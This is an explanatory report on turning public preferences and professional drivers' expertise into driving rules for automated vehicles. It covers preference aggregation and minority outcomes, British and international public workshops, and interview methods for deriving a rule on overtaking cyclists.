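The researchers also tested how often averaging changes the result. They drew 3,000 cases and compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count among voters sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

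These figures were calculated as if the individual models were correct, but each model was fitted to little data. The average visitor made about 14 comparisons, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 voters and five options per case, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter produced the right collective winner 84.3% of the time with 10 features and 74.6% of the time with 20. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this error to cancel out across a million voters, and they cite later work that improved predictions by sharing information between voters' models. When they and others applied the method to food donations in Pittsburgh, many participants answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

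If people do not decide by adding up weighted features, models that assume they do will share errors that more answers or more voters will not cancel out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a donor kidney, found that participants' ways of deciding varied a good deal and that simple models of them were inaccurate. It concludes that a combination of inaccurate models cannot represent the population.

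### How a minority fares under averaging

Averaging may treat some voters badly even with perfect models. Suppose 70% of people care only about feature A, such as the delay, and 30% care only about feature B, such as the gap left for the cyclist. Two options differ by a on feature A and by b on feature B, where a and b are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and positive values favour the first option. The majority's choice depends on the sign of a, the minority's on the sign of b, and the average model's on the sign of 0.7a + 0.3b.

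The groups disagree when a and b have opposite signs, which happens half the time. If u and v are the sizes of a and b, ignoring their signs, the average matches the minority's preference when 0.3v is greater than 0.7u, which means u is less than 3/7 of v. Since u and v are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, every disputed case is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The cases where the minority prevails form a right triangle with legs of 1 and 3/7. Its area is ½ × 3/7 = 3/14, so the minority prevails in about 21% of disputed cases.

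By the same argument, a minority that makes up a share s of the population wins a fraction s / (2(1 − s)) of the disputed cases. A 10% minority wins 1/18 of them, or about 6%. As minorities get smaller, the fraction they win approaches half their share.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, prove a similar result for a more general case. They also assume two groups whose members all agree with each other, but the groups may care about the same features to different degrees. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows measures their disagreement. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority's fraction of disputed cases is the angle between the average and the majority, divided by the angle between the two groups. The following figures come from applying this formula:

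| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The 90° row matches the example above, in which the groups care about entirely different things. Its figures are slightly higher than 21% and 6% because the options vary in a different way. The last row is the most worrying because, as the groups disagree more, a minority has more need of its share of the decisions but averaging gives it less of that share.

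With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2% is how often the averaged model agreed with the majority. In the 70–30 example, averaging departs from the majority in 21% of the disputed cases, which are half of the total, so it would score only 89%. The 98.2% score means that averaging is a good fast substitute for majority voting, but also that the minority's choice hardly ever prevailed in the Moral Machine data.

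Feffer and colleagues also model what happens when people misstate their preferences to get their way. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that brings the average exactly to its own true preference. In the 70–30 example, the majority would report a weight of about 0.90 on A and −0.43 on B, as if it disliked a wide gap for the cyclist. The B weights then cancel (0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0), and the majority wins every dispute. The majority also wins every dispute whenever the groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report alone. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no such equilibrium exists.

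Visitors to a website in 2016 had little reason to plan like this, and they answered questions instead of reporting weights. The risk would be greater in a public consultation whose results directly set vehicles' driving rules, particularly if a motoring or cycling organisation told its members how to answer.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to take the median of each weight instead of the mean, since a median barely moves when someone exaggerates. But Feffer and colleagues point out that with two groups, the median follows the majority's preference and ignores the minority's, even if everyone is honest. In the 70–30 example, this makes the weight on B zero.

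They also consider random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and uses that person's preferences. A 30% minority then prevails in 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. The drawback is that chance decides and everyone else's opinion is ignored. For vehicles, the frequency of the draw matters a lot. With a single draw for a whole fleet, every car could end up following one eccentric person's preferences. With a new draw for each manoeuvre, cyclists could not predict what the car behind them would do.

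Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that developers can build such a lottery into one model, which chooses partly at random and serves each person as well on average as the lottery would. Any single choice is still no more predictable. They also prove that a lottery can perform extremely badly when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. This pattern did not generally arise in their four datasets, one of them from the Moral Machine.

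Averaging handles strong preferences better than the lottery does, which counting wins doesn't show. In the 70–30 example, the minority wins when it has a lot at stake and the majority has little. When each disputed case is weighted by how much a group has at stake in it, the minority gets its way on 29% of its total stake, and the majority gives up 6% of its own. Under a lottery, both figures would be 30%. This is a strong argument for averaging when groups care about different things. The argument is weaker for small minorities, since a 10% group gets only 7% by this measure, and it assumes that one group's points are worth the same as another's.

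A designer can also keep the average and adjust it. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for the model with the highest average benefit among those that leave no person or group below a chosen floor. The solution is another weighted average, with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below the floor. The extra weight can be modest. In the 70–30 example, raising the minority's weight from 0.30 to 0.375 would give it 30% of the disputed cases. In the researchers' tests on people's preferences between chatbot responses, stricter floors lowered the average benefit, mainly because protecting a few people reduced it a lot.

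Another approach is to share out decisions over time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study voting rules under which a group that makes up 30% of voters and always agrees must get its way in at least about 30% of a long series of decisions. They tested these rules by training a separate preference model on each country's Moral Machine answers and having the models vote on new dilemmas. When the countries disagreed, the rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country.

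This would be strange for individual manoeuvres, because the room a cyclist gets would depend on whose turn it was. It makes more sense for a list of rules. If a developer had to settle 20 questions about cyclists, queues and junctions, a consistent 30% minority would get its way on about six of them, and every car would then follow the same list every day.

### What the designer still has to decide

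Whoever combines the choices must also decide who the voters are, because no formula determines this. Noothigattu and colleagues give every visitor to the website an equal vote, so young men and countries with many visitors dominate the average. Chandak and colleagues give every country one vote, regardless of its size.

The choice of weighting can reverse a result. Suppose a survey covers two regions. People in the first prefer crossing to waiting by an average of 1 point, and people in the second prefer waiting by 3 points. The first region supplied 90% of the answers but has 60% of the population. Counting every answer equally gives an average preference of 0.6 points for crossing, but weighting the regions by population gives an average preference of 0.6 points for waiting.

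| Weighting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer equal | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 | Cross |
| By population | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Wait |
| Every region equal | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.0 | Wait |

Weighting by population is the easiest to defend when one rule has to cover both regions. If each region can have its own rule, the regions' choices may not need to be combined, but cars that cross borders then become a problem again. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them. They add that a developer who simply pools all the answers also sets weights by choosing whom to ask.

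Pooling answers from different situations carries a further risk. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that many methods of combining moral evaluations can violate the weak Pareto principle if they ignore context. Under this principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The paper compares the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the total. For example, suppose that on country roads people approve of 8 out of 10 crossings and 70 out of 100 waits, while in towns they approve of 30 out of 100 crossings and 2 out of 10 waits. Crossing has the higher approval rate in both places, but waiting leads by 65% to 35% in the pooled data because most of the waits took place on country roads, where people approve of both options more often.

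The designer also decides what goes to a vote, and can narrow it by removing features. For example, a developer who followed the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by personal features would have to merge most of the 20 character counts into a single count of people.

Another way is to remove options. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should rule out before anyone makes the final choice. Each voter both ranks the options and marks those that are acceptable. The researchers propose three grounds for exclusion:

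- **Too little support.** An option needs approval from some minimum share of voters, such as half.
- **Serious harm to a minority.** A group can block options that all its members find unacceptable and rank near the bottom, and larger groups can block more. For example, if a third of voters reject three out of ten passing policies and rank them last, they can block all three, however popular these are with everyone else.
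- **A clearly better alternative.** If some options are acceptable to everyone, the rest should go.

In 60 test cases built from Moral Machine data, each with 137 voters and 100 possible policies, a rule with only the minority veto always allowed at least one policy that most voters rejected. A rule that combined all three grounds left only policies that every voter accepted. But the researchers inferred what was acceptable from models of the voters' preferences, and people asked directly might accept fewer policies.

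Excluding an option can also break a cycle, and the choice of which option to exclude then decides the result. Suppose that in the three-group example only group 3 finds squeezing past acceptable. A threshold of one half removes squeezing past, and waiting beats crossing by two to one. If the cyclist is instead doing 12 mph, crossing is illegal. The same voters then choose between waiting and squeezing past, and squeezing past wins by two to one. A designer who screened the options only for explicit legal prohibitions would therefore end up with a car that passes the cyclist at 0.7 metres, because the 1.5-metre gap is only advice.

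## Public workshops on what good driving means

An aggregation procedure combines the answers people give, including those given within seconds of seeing a picture. Deliberation is meant to improve the answers first, by having participants learn about the subject, question experts and hear each other's views before they judge. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), this gives people time to discuss trade-offs before they form a view. A series of workshops reaches perhaps a hundred people, while a website can reach millions, and workshops usually produce a written report instead of a set of votes.

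### How a deliberative study is run

Organisers start by recruiting a varied group, often from contrasting places. The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) recruited 177 people in rural Alnwick, the town of Taunton and the city of Manchester. It added another 64 from groups such as teenagers, over-65s, disabled people and people who rarely use the internet.

Organisers then inform participants about the subject, usually through videos, printed material and talks. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (CAV stands for connected and automated vehicle), a British government project from 2018, brought together over 150 people in five places for three workshops each. Traverse used an evening to introduce the subject, a full day to find the limits of what people would accept, and a half-day to discuss solutions. Participants in the 2022 exploration met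 over three weeks and rode in a self-driving vehicle.

Organisers differ on whether experts should attend. British workshops have included sessions in which participants question them. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' debate on driverless vehicles* describes French debates with no experts present, where people could talk without fear of being judged. Participants may adopt an expert's opinions along with the facts, but if no expert attends, a false belief about what sensors can detect may go uncorrected.

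A scenario exercise then asks people to apply their principles to a case. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) described a self-driving bus that brakes hard to avoid an elderly pedestrian and throws its standing passengers off balance. The facilitators later replaced the pedestrian with a dog, then added a moped close behind that might hit the bus if it stopped suddenly. One participant preferred endangering the moped rider to endangering the dog, because the rider was breaking the law by following too closely. Changing one detail at a time shows what an answer depends on, and discussion lets participants explain their reasons, which they can't do by clicking on a picture.

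Organisers usually ask the same survey questions before and after the workshops. A change in the answers doesn't prove that the workshops caused it, since participants may also have read the news in the meantime. For comparison, researchers in the 2022 exploration polled 750 non-participating residents near the trial sites before the trials and another 750 afterwards, and ran a national survey of 4,027 people. They also questioned the participants again six months later.

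### Six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk

The most recent British study examined what the public understands by "careful and competent human drivers". Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as such drivers. An earlier call for evidence had revealed very different ideas of how well these drivers drive, so the Department for Transport commissioned public workshops on the phrase. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran them with DJS Research. The department published the results in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* on 17 June 2026 to inform its principles.

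The researchers chose Leicester as a city, Stirling as a semi-urban area, and Acle and its surrounding villages in Norfolk as a rural one. They held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers for each area. Fifteen drivers from each area attended, along with 14 non-drivers from Leicester, 14 from Stirling and 11 from around Acle, making 84 people in total. The rural workshops were in Norwich, and the journey deterred some villagers without cars. People who struggle to get to a workshop may have the most to gain from automated vehicles, so their absence matters even though the shortfall was small.

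Each participant attended one session, expected to last up to three and a half hours according to DG Cities' *Start of new DfT research into public perceptions of automated vehicles*. Participants first talked about road safety where they lived. They then watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert and heard an introduction to the careful and competent standard. Groups then did three exercises, sorting driving scenarios, working through a journey to hospital, and sorting types of evidence that a vehicle is safe.

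The published report contains neither the scenario cards nor separate results for the first two exercises, so readers cannot tell which case produced which answer. Its general findings do mention a few cases. For example, non-drivers in Stirling wanted a vehicle to merge at a roundabout without dithering, and to anticipate the hazard when a child is in the road. When something had gone wrong in a scenario, participants rarely accepted an excuse and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident.

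Judging by its title, the hospital exercise was about the passenger's perspective. The researchers report people's views on riding in an automated bus but don't link them to the exercise. Most drivers in Stirling wanted to see sufficient data before trying one, and rural drivers were also reluctant. Several rural non-drivers would have got on because they believed that somebody would have tested the system thoroughly. The results on what evidence people would trust are clearer. In the survey afterwards, 35 of the 84 participants said they would trust independent certification or audits most, and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. Nobody wanted manufacturers to set the standard themselves.

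### Behaviour instead of crash figures

When asked what makes a careful and competent driver, participants listed things that drivers do. Hardly anyone mentioned crash rates unprompted, and most people knew little about them.

| | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Named by both groups | Considerate, obeys the rules, anticipates, communicates well | The same |
| Named mainly by one group | Predictable, adaptable | Attentive, calm, aware of conditions and of what the vehicle can do |
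| Expected of an automated vehicle | Considerate and human-like, legal, well maintained with fail-safes | Copes with complex conditions, legal, communicates clearly with all road users |

Some of these qualities are no use to a developer because they only rule out human weaknesses that software doesn't have. Non-drivers, for example, wanted a driver who stays calm, sober and off the phone. Other qualities are hard to put into software. Participants in Leicester asked for common sense and intuition, such as noticing from small signs that another road user is about to do something.

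The facilitators also presented figures for people killed or seriously injured on the roads. Most participants thought the figures confirmed their existing views. Those who considered most drivers careful and competent found the number proportionate to the amount of driving in Britain, and the others found it high. A few changed their minds. One person in the rural non-drivers' workshop connected the figures with almost daily reports of accidents on the A47, a local main road, and stopped believing that most drivers were careful.

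The researchers recommend that the government base the standard on behaviour and treat safety outcomes as the result of that behaviour. This suits driving rules because an engineer can program a vehicle to leave a gap but not to have fewer crashes. Drivers in Leicester agreed that arriving without incident is not enough if the driver broke rules on the way. But a list of good behaviours can't establish that a vehicle injures fewer people, so the researchers want developers to provide statistics as well.

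Drivers and non-drivers disagreed most about the driving they see now. Most drivers in all three places thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. These non-drivers felt unsafe near home and described frequent crashes and impatient drivers, although some conceded that bad driving is more memorable.

Rural drivers and non-drivers also disagreed about the kind of choice a car faces behind a slow cyclist. Drivers wanted an automated vehicle to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre requires it, and not to be so cautious that it frustrates other people. Non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code without deviation and to break the law only to avoid an accident. Crossing to pass a cyclist doing 9 mph on a clear road is legal, so it would satisfy both groups. At 12 mph crossing is illegal, and the drivers' views suggest that the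 car should cross anyway, while the non-drivers' views suggest that it should wait.

Drivers and non-drivers met separately, so neither group heard the other's case. Non-drivers probably spoke more freely about bad driving without drivers present, but the two groups couldn't debate each other, which is much of the point of deliberating.

### Accepting a vague phrase

Many participants found "careful and competent" too loose for a safety standard. One called it "quite woolly". A driver in Stirling complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means", one for each person in the workshop. Rural drivers suggested "safe and competent" instead, because they thought safety was easier to measure than care. Others wanted to add "considerate" or "experienced", since someone who passed the test last month may be careful and competent but has met few difficult situations.

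Participants also disagreed about how high the standard was. Among the non-drivers in Stirling, one thought that half of all drivers met it, while others argued that automated vehicles should be better than the top 5%. The facilitators then showed a graph that ran from dangerous driving up to careful and competent driving, with the average driver below careful and competent. Once participants understood that "careful and competent" meant better than average, most accepted it.

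| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The share agreeing that the standard can apply to both humans and automated vehicles also rose, from 55% to 89%. "Not sure" answers fell much more than "no" answers, so the workshops seem mainly to have helped people who had no firm opinion. There was no comparison group, and at least three people who answered the first survey did not answer the second, but a shift this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

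It is less certain what people agreed to, because the organisers' explanation of the standard won them over. The researchers describe the standard as equivalent to that of "the very best drivers", but the Department for Transport's web page about the research calls it the legal benchmark for whether a human driver is driving safely, which sounds like something every motorist has to meet. The survey therefore shows that people support a demanding standard, but not that they would read the words of the Act as setting one. The explanation may have affected other findings too. The researchers acknowledge that participants had already learned that the standard was high when they judged the incident scenario, in which they accepted so few excuses.

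Some participants wanted a more exact standard and pointed to professionals. A driver in Leicester suggested an advanced driving test, and others liked the idea because candidates drive as well as they can while someone watches and scores them. Another participant, who had been a driving instructor for 22 years, thought an automated vehicle should match an experienced instructor. Non-drivers in Leicester said that a competent person would "drive like a driving instructor". These participants wanted a standard that a trained person could apply, and were not asking to write the rules themselves. Driving examiners already have written frameworks for applying such a standard.

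### Citizen dialogues in 15 cities

A much larger series of deliberations asked broader questions. *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports on dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities across North America, Europe and Asia. The dialogues were part of a project that Missions Publiques coordinated. *What do people want?* (Wiatrak and Mathieu, 2019) reports that the project covered 24 cities and territories in eight countries, and that each dialogue lasted a full day, with six working sessions and four information videos. Participants answered around fifty questions.

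Chng and colleagues found participants optimistic in every city, but trust fell as the level of automation rose. They suspect this was partly because organisers usually explain automation as a series of levels, from a car that assists its driver to one that needs no driver, which may make each level look harder and more dangerous than the last. Participants preferred driverless technology in public transport to other uses. They trusted national governments most to lead its introduction, because governments can set standards and have a duty to protect citizens. The British participants of 2026 also wanted the government, not the industry, to set the standard.

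The organisers had help from parties with an interest in the subject. *Our Driverless Futures*, by the American partner CSPO, describes how experts and stakeholders developed the themes and questions at workshops in Washington and Paris. *Moving on* (Mathieu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2019) lists the partners of the French debate, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the insurer Allianz and the public transport operator Keolis. Keolis would welcome a finding that people want driverless buses, but that does not mean it influenced the result. Participants in the British exploration of 2022 also gave priority to shared and public transport.

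Little of this bears on how a vehicle should drive. LKYCIC, a research centre that helped to organise the Singapore dialogue in April 2019, reports in *What do Singaporeans want from Driverless Mobility?* that people discussed their aspirations, their concerns and who should own the data. *What Type of Self-Driving Vehicle Do Citizens Imagine?* describes a more recent dialogue in five European countries that went further into practical detail, but its participants designed transport services for their area, not driving rules. Such results help a city decide whether to have automated buses, but they don't show how a bus should drive at a junction.

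### A self-driving bus and double white lines

In the Ethical Roads study, Reed and colleagues did ask about driving. They set out to find what they call an ethical goal function, a mathematical description of the values that society wants a vehicle to follow. Reed Mobility led the work and DG Cities took part. Both later took part in the 2026 workshops, so the two studies are not fully independent.

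The researchers chose one example, a 12-passenger city bus with no driver and a top speed of 25 mph. In late 2022 they recruited people for an online survey, mostly through Facebook, and analysed 1,502 usable responses. Respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Afterwards, 15 people each attended one of two three-hour workshops in London, where they discussed scenarios and ranked eight values. Nine others had accepted an invitation but did not come.

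| The bus should... | Mean agreement (0–10) |
|---|---|
| not cross double white lines to overtake a cyclist doing 14 mph, just to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| swerve across double white lines to avoid a pedestrian | 7.32 |
| take emergency action for a pedestrian, even at some risk to its passengers | 6.96 |
| put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
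| take more risks to make up lost time | 3.39 |

Respondents sided with the law on the cyclist, who is too fast for the 10 mph exception. But the statement described crossing as breaking the rules for the sake of traffic, and didn't mention the exception. So the answers don't show what people would want if the cyclist were going 9 mph, or whether they would still object to crossing if the purpose was to give the cyclist more room.

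The survey and the workshops appeared to conflict on how important it is to obey the law. For the survey, the researchers estimated how much each value mattered by adding up agreement with statements that favoured it, subtracting agreement with statements that went against it, and taking the average. Legality scored low on this measure, but in the workshops it ranked third of eight, behind the safety of other road users and trust in manufacturers and regulators, and ahead of the safety of passengers. Reed and colleagues call this an intriguing inconsistency and recommend more research.

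The arithmetic may be part of the explanation. The answers to the two statements about white lines both fit a simple rule, which is to obey the markings unless someone is about to get hurt. The rural non-drivers of 2026 described almost the same rule. But if those two statements were the only ones on legality, with the first counting for it and the second against it, the score would be (7.68 − 7.32) / 2 = 0.18 on a scale from −10 to 10, as if people didn't care about the law. The London participants, by contrast, had no specific case to consider when they ranked the statement that vehicles must obey the rules "at all times". When they did think of cases, some hesitated. One insisted that the bus should not break the law, then wondered what it would do at a traffic light stuck on red.

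### What the answers leave open

The London workshops produced five "ethical red lines" with broad support. Self-driving vehicles should improve safety, operate within a clear legal framework, take no risks to save time or money, protect all road users equally, and share data with suitable parties such as insurers and the police. The participants didn't mean the third one literally, which would forbid overtaking a cyclist because every pass adds some risk to save time. One pointed out that a bus has to edge out at a blocked junction or it will never leave, and said, "The bus must take some risks." The researchers needed to know how much risk is acceptable, but they found no agreement on this. They concluded that many topics could not be described mathematically.

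The 2026 workshops were no more precise. Rural drivers wanted a driver to leave "more than enough space" when passing others, which clearly excludes passing a cyclist at 0.7 metres, but an engineer would still have to choose the figures. Deliberation yields principles and very few rules, though participants' reasons help in applying those principles. For instance, a London participant put other road users before passengers because passengers chose to board the bus, while the others did not choose the risk. Nobody mentioned cyclists, but the argument applies equally to them.

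Small groups can produce such reasons, but they can't show how many people share them. If 19% of Leicester's non-drivers thought that most drivers were careful and competent, a random group of 14 would include none of them about one time in twenty, and the actual group was not random. The 2026 report warns that its study was not representative and that "we did not try to establish what most people in the country would think". It recommends testing the wording of the safety principles on a representative sample. The 2022 exploration had more participants, but they were more optimistic about technology than the other groups in the study, so they may have been readier to accept self-driving vehicles than the wider public.

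Discussion doesn't necessarily bring people's views closer together, either. In the first London workshop, participants rated their belief that self-driving services would benefit them and their community at an average of 5.88 out of 10, both at the start and at the end. Five of the eight changed their scores, two upwards and three downwards, but the changes cancelled out.

Framing by the organisers is harder to correct than a small sample, because recruiting more people doesn't remove it. In the 2022 exploration, the most influential information was the high percentage of collisions in which human error plays a part. Participants heard it in an expert's video, and for the rest of the study they broadly took it for granted that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer. The figure doesn't establish that, because a vehicle might avoid the errors humans make but add new ones of its own.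 In another series of workshops, described in DG Cities' *How to make self-driving cars safe*, the organisers introduced self-driving vehicles by comparing them with the automation in aeroplanes, lifts and escalators, which are familiar and mostly safe but don't share a road with cyclists. A comparison with a learner driver would probably have led to a different discussion. Organisers could reduce the problem by having critics and supporters of the technology agree on the material beforehand, or by giving different groups different introductions and comparing the results.

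Reed and colleagues propose replacing verbal descriptions with computer simulations to get more exact answers. They noticed that workshop participants often pictured the same scenario differently, so some disagreements may have been about facts rather than values. A simulation would show participants the exact gap in traffic instead of leaving them to imagine it. If one person judged it safe for the vehicle to pull out, the next would see a smaller gap, and so on until the researchers found the size at which answers changed from safe to unsafe. The same method could show a car passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres, then 1.3, then 1.1. This would produce a number that an engineer could use, but participants would have to judge by eye how dangerous each pass was, and many of them would never have driven past a cyclist.

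## Getting rules from professional drivers

Professional drivers can judge by eye how dangerous a pass is, because they have made, taught or assessed thousands of them. They can also put figures on phrases that workshop participants left vague, such as "more than enough space". But different driving jobs teach different things, so a developer has to choose which professionals to ask and what to ask them.

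### What each profession knows

Taxi and lorry drivers spend the most time on the road. For *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues (2022) interviewed American truck drivers who covered around 100,000 km a year and Uber and Lyft drivers who covered up to 80,000, compared with about 12,500 for an ordinary driver. Taxi drivers learn how traffic behaves in one city, including where cyclists swing out to avoid a drain, while lorry drivers learn how long a heavy vehicle takes to stop and how much of the road they can't see in its mirrors.

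Driving instructors have to explain driving to people who can't do it yet, which is similar to explaining it to a programmer. They also know many of the ways beginners misunderstand instructions. Examiners judge driving against a written standard and have to be able to justify each fault they record. However, they see each candidate for well under an hour and seldom learn how that person drives afterwards.

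Police drivers with advanced training learn to read the road a long way ahead, and many have attended crashes and seen how they happened. They are also exempt from some traffic laws, such as speed limits in an emergency, so some of what they know is about driving that no automated taxi should do.

Test drivers of automated vehicles sit at the wheel while the system drives. In British trials they must be ready, able and willing to take back control, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Each time they take over, they are judging a manoeuvre, and the vehicle can log the speeds and distances involved. They probably know better than anyone what the software gets wrong, but they usually work for the company that makes it.

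### Interviews and commentary

Professional drivers who are asked for their rules will mostly recite the Highway Code. Asking about one difficult incident works better. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the best-known procedure of this kind, the critical decision method, in the 1980s. They had interviewed fire commanders who made good decisions quickly but often didn't think they had decided anything.

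The interviewee first tells the story of the incident without interruption. The interviewer then draws up a timeline and goes back over each point where events could have gone differently, asking what the person saw, expected and considered doing. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have done or what would have changed the decision. Difficult incidents are the most useful because people remember them, whereas hardly anyone remembers an ordinary pass. However, interviewees know how the incident ended and may remember their reasons as better than they were.

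In *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, an early version of the American study, Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) list questions that would make a good start. They asked drivers whether a split-second decision had ever prevented a crash, what exactly happened, and what could have happened.

In commentary driving, drivers say aloud what they see, what might happen and what to do about it while they are driving, so they don't have to recall it later. British police drivers practise it in training, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, requires it of prospective examiners. According to DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025), candidates spend about five minutes of the roughly 45-minute assessment drive describing their observations, how they are prioritising risk and how they plan to respond.

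A developer can record the commentary in a car with sensors, then check the log for how far ahead the road was visible and how fast the cyclist was going when the driver said "clear now". After 30 or 40 passes, the developer can compare the shortest visible distance the driver accepted with the longest one the driver refused.

Speech is slow, though. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word remark takes four seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 54 metres. Drivers also tend to fall silent when the road gets busy, which is when their reasons would be most interesting. Playing back the video afterwards and asking about the silences partly solves this, but the answers then depend on memory again.

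### From "I go when it's clear" to a rule

In a hypothetical interview about passing cyclists on a road with a solid line, a driving instructor first says, "I go when it's clear." When the interviewer asks about a difficult occasion, she remembers following a cyclist out of a bend at about 9 mph and waiting until the road straightened to pull out. The interviewer later measures the distances to the landmarks she mentions.

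| Question | Answer | What goes into the rule |
|---|---|---|
| What did "clear" mean there? | Nothing coming, and nobody about to pull out of the farm | No vehicle in the opposite lane or waiting at an entrance along the way |
| How far could you see? | To the pub (240 metres) | A view of 240 metres is enough |
| Would you have gone if you could see only as far as the postbox? | Just about (200 metres) | So is 200 metres |
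| And only as far as the bus stop? | No (150 metres) | 150 metres is too short |
| What about the cyclist would have stopped you? | Looking over his shoulder, or wobbling | The cyclist has kept within 30 centimetres of a straight line for three seconds and is not looking round or signalling |
| What if a van had appeared? | If I wasn't alongside yet, I'd have dropped back | Abandon the pass if a vehicle appears before the car draws level with the back wheel |

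An engineer can check the 200-metre figure. The earlier calculation, in which the car would meet an oncoming one that started 103 metres away, assumed that the car pulling out was already doing 25 mph. But the instructor had been following at 9 mph and had to speed up first. If her car accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, it takes 4.8 seconds to reach 25 mph and gains 17 of the 30 metres it needs in that time. The remaining 13 metres take another 1.8 seconds.

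The whole pass therefore takes 6.6 seconds instead of 4.2. In that time the instructor's car covers 56 metres and the oncoming car covers 88, so they would meet if they started about 145 metres apart. A margin of two seconds at the end adds 49 metres, for a total of 194. The instructor has never done this calculation, but she would pass if the oncoming car were 200 metres away and wait if it were 150 metres away.

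A first draft of the rule might then read as follows. The vehicle may cross the solid line to pass a cyclist who has been travelling at 10 mph or less for three seconds if it can see 200 metres of empty road, nobody is waiting to pull out, the cyclist is riding steadily, and the gap will be at least 1.5 metres. If any of these conditions is not met, it waits behind the cyclist. If another vehicle appears before it is alongside the cyclist, it drops back.

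The 10 mph comes from the law, the 1.5 metres comes from the Highway Code, and the instructor supplied or confirmed most of the rest. The interviewer guessed the three seconds and the 30 centimetres from what the instructor seemed to mean by "steady", so the instructor needs to see them on video before anyone relies on them.

Her experience is a good guide to whether a two-second margin leaves enough time to recover from a mistake, but not to how much risk an oncoming driver should bear so that a passenger arrives sooner.

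### Finding the exceptions

One instructor has met only some of the situations the rule will cover, so the next step is to show the draft to other professionals and ask each of them separately for a case in which following it would be wrong. A facilitator collects the cases, removes the names and sends the list to everyone. They each say how the rule should change, and the process repeats until new cases no longer change it. This resembles the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts without letting the loudest dominate.

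Suppose a lorry driver asks about six cyclists riding in single file. They add perhaps 25 metres to the distance that the car has to gain. At 25 mph this takes another 3.5 seconds, in which the car and an oncoming vehicle close a further 86 metres. The car then needs a view of about 280 metres, so 200 is far too short. A police driver might object that people do 40 mph on this road, whatever the limit. For a single cyclist, that raises the view needed from 194 metres to 232.

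Both objections are reasons to replace the fixed distance with a calculation. The road must be clear for the distance the vehicle will travel during the pass, plus the distance an oncoming vehicle could travel in that time, plus the margin. This formula covers cases that would otherwise each need an exception.

Other objections cannot be expressed as a formula. If an ambulance comes up behind, or the cyclist waves the vehicle past, the group has to add an exception or decide which rule takes priority. In an interview study of crash ethics, an engineer warned against writing such lists for a machine, because "you'll soon run out of lists". The warning has some merit, and a rule that ends with "otherwise wait" is safer than one that ends with "otherwise go", because a forgotten case then delays the vehicle and probably kills nobody.

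The number of professionals interviewed matters more here than in most interview research, because a rare hazard may not recur across interviews the way themes do. Dubljević and colleagues consider nine interviews sufficient because researchers generally accept that six uncover about 80% of the themes. But if only one driver in 20 has ever encountered a particular hazard, such as a child's trailer hidden behind a bicycle, there is a 63% chance (0.95⁹) that none of nine drivers has encountered it. Reducing that chance to 10% takes 45 drivers.

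### Borrowing the driving examiner's framework

Driving examiners already have a written method for deciding whether somebody drives well enough. Under DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, they watch the candidate and compare what they see with a set of competencies. The Chief Driving Examiner sets the standard, and trainers and supervisors work to keep it uniform, though how closely examiners agree has to be measured. In the British car test, a candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, or for more than 15 minor ones.

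DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, turned this framework into behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. According to *Automated vehicles*, they intend to use the competencies first for companies that want to run driverless pilots and need a vehicle special order, which exempts a vehicle from certain legal requirements. Later they expect to use them when authorising vehicles under the full regulations.

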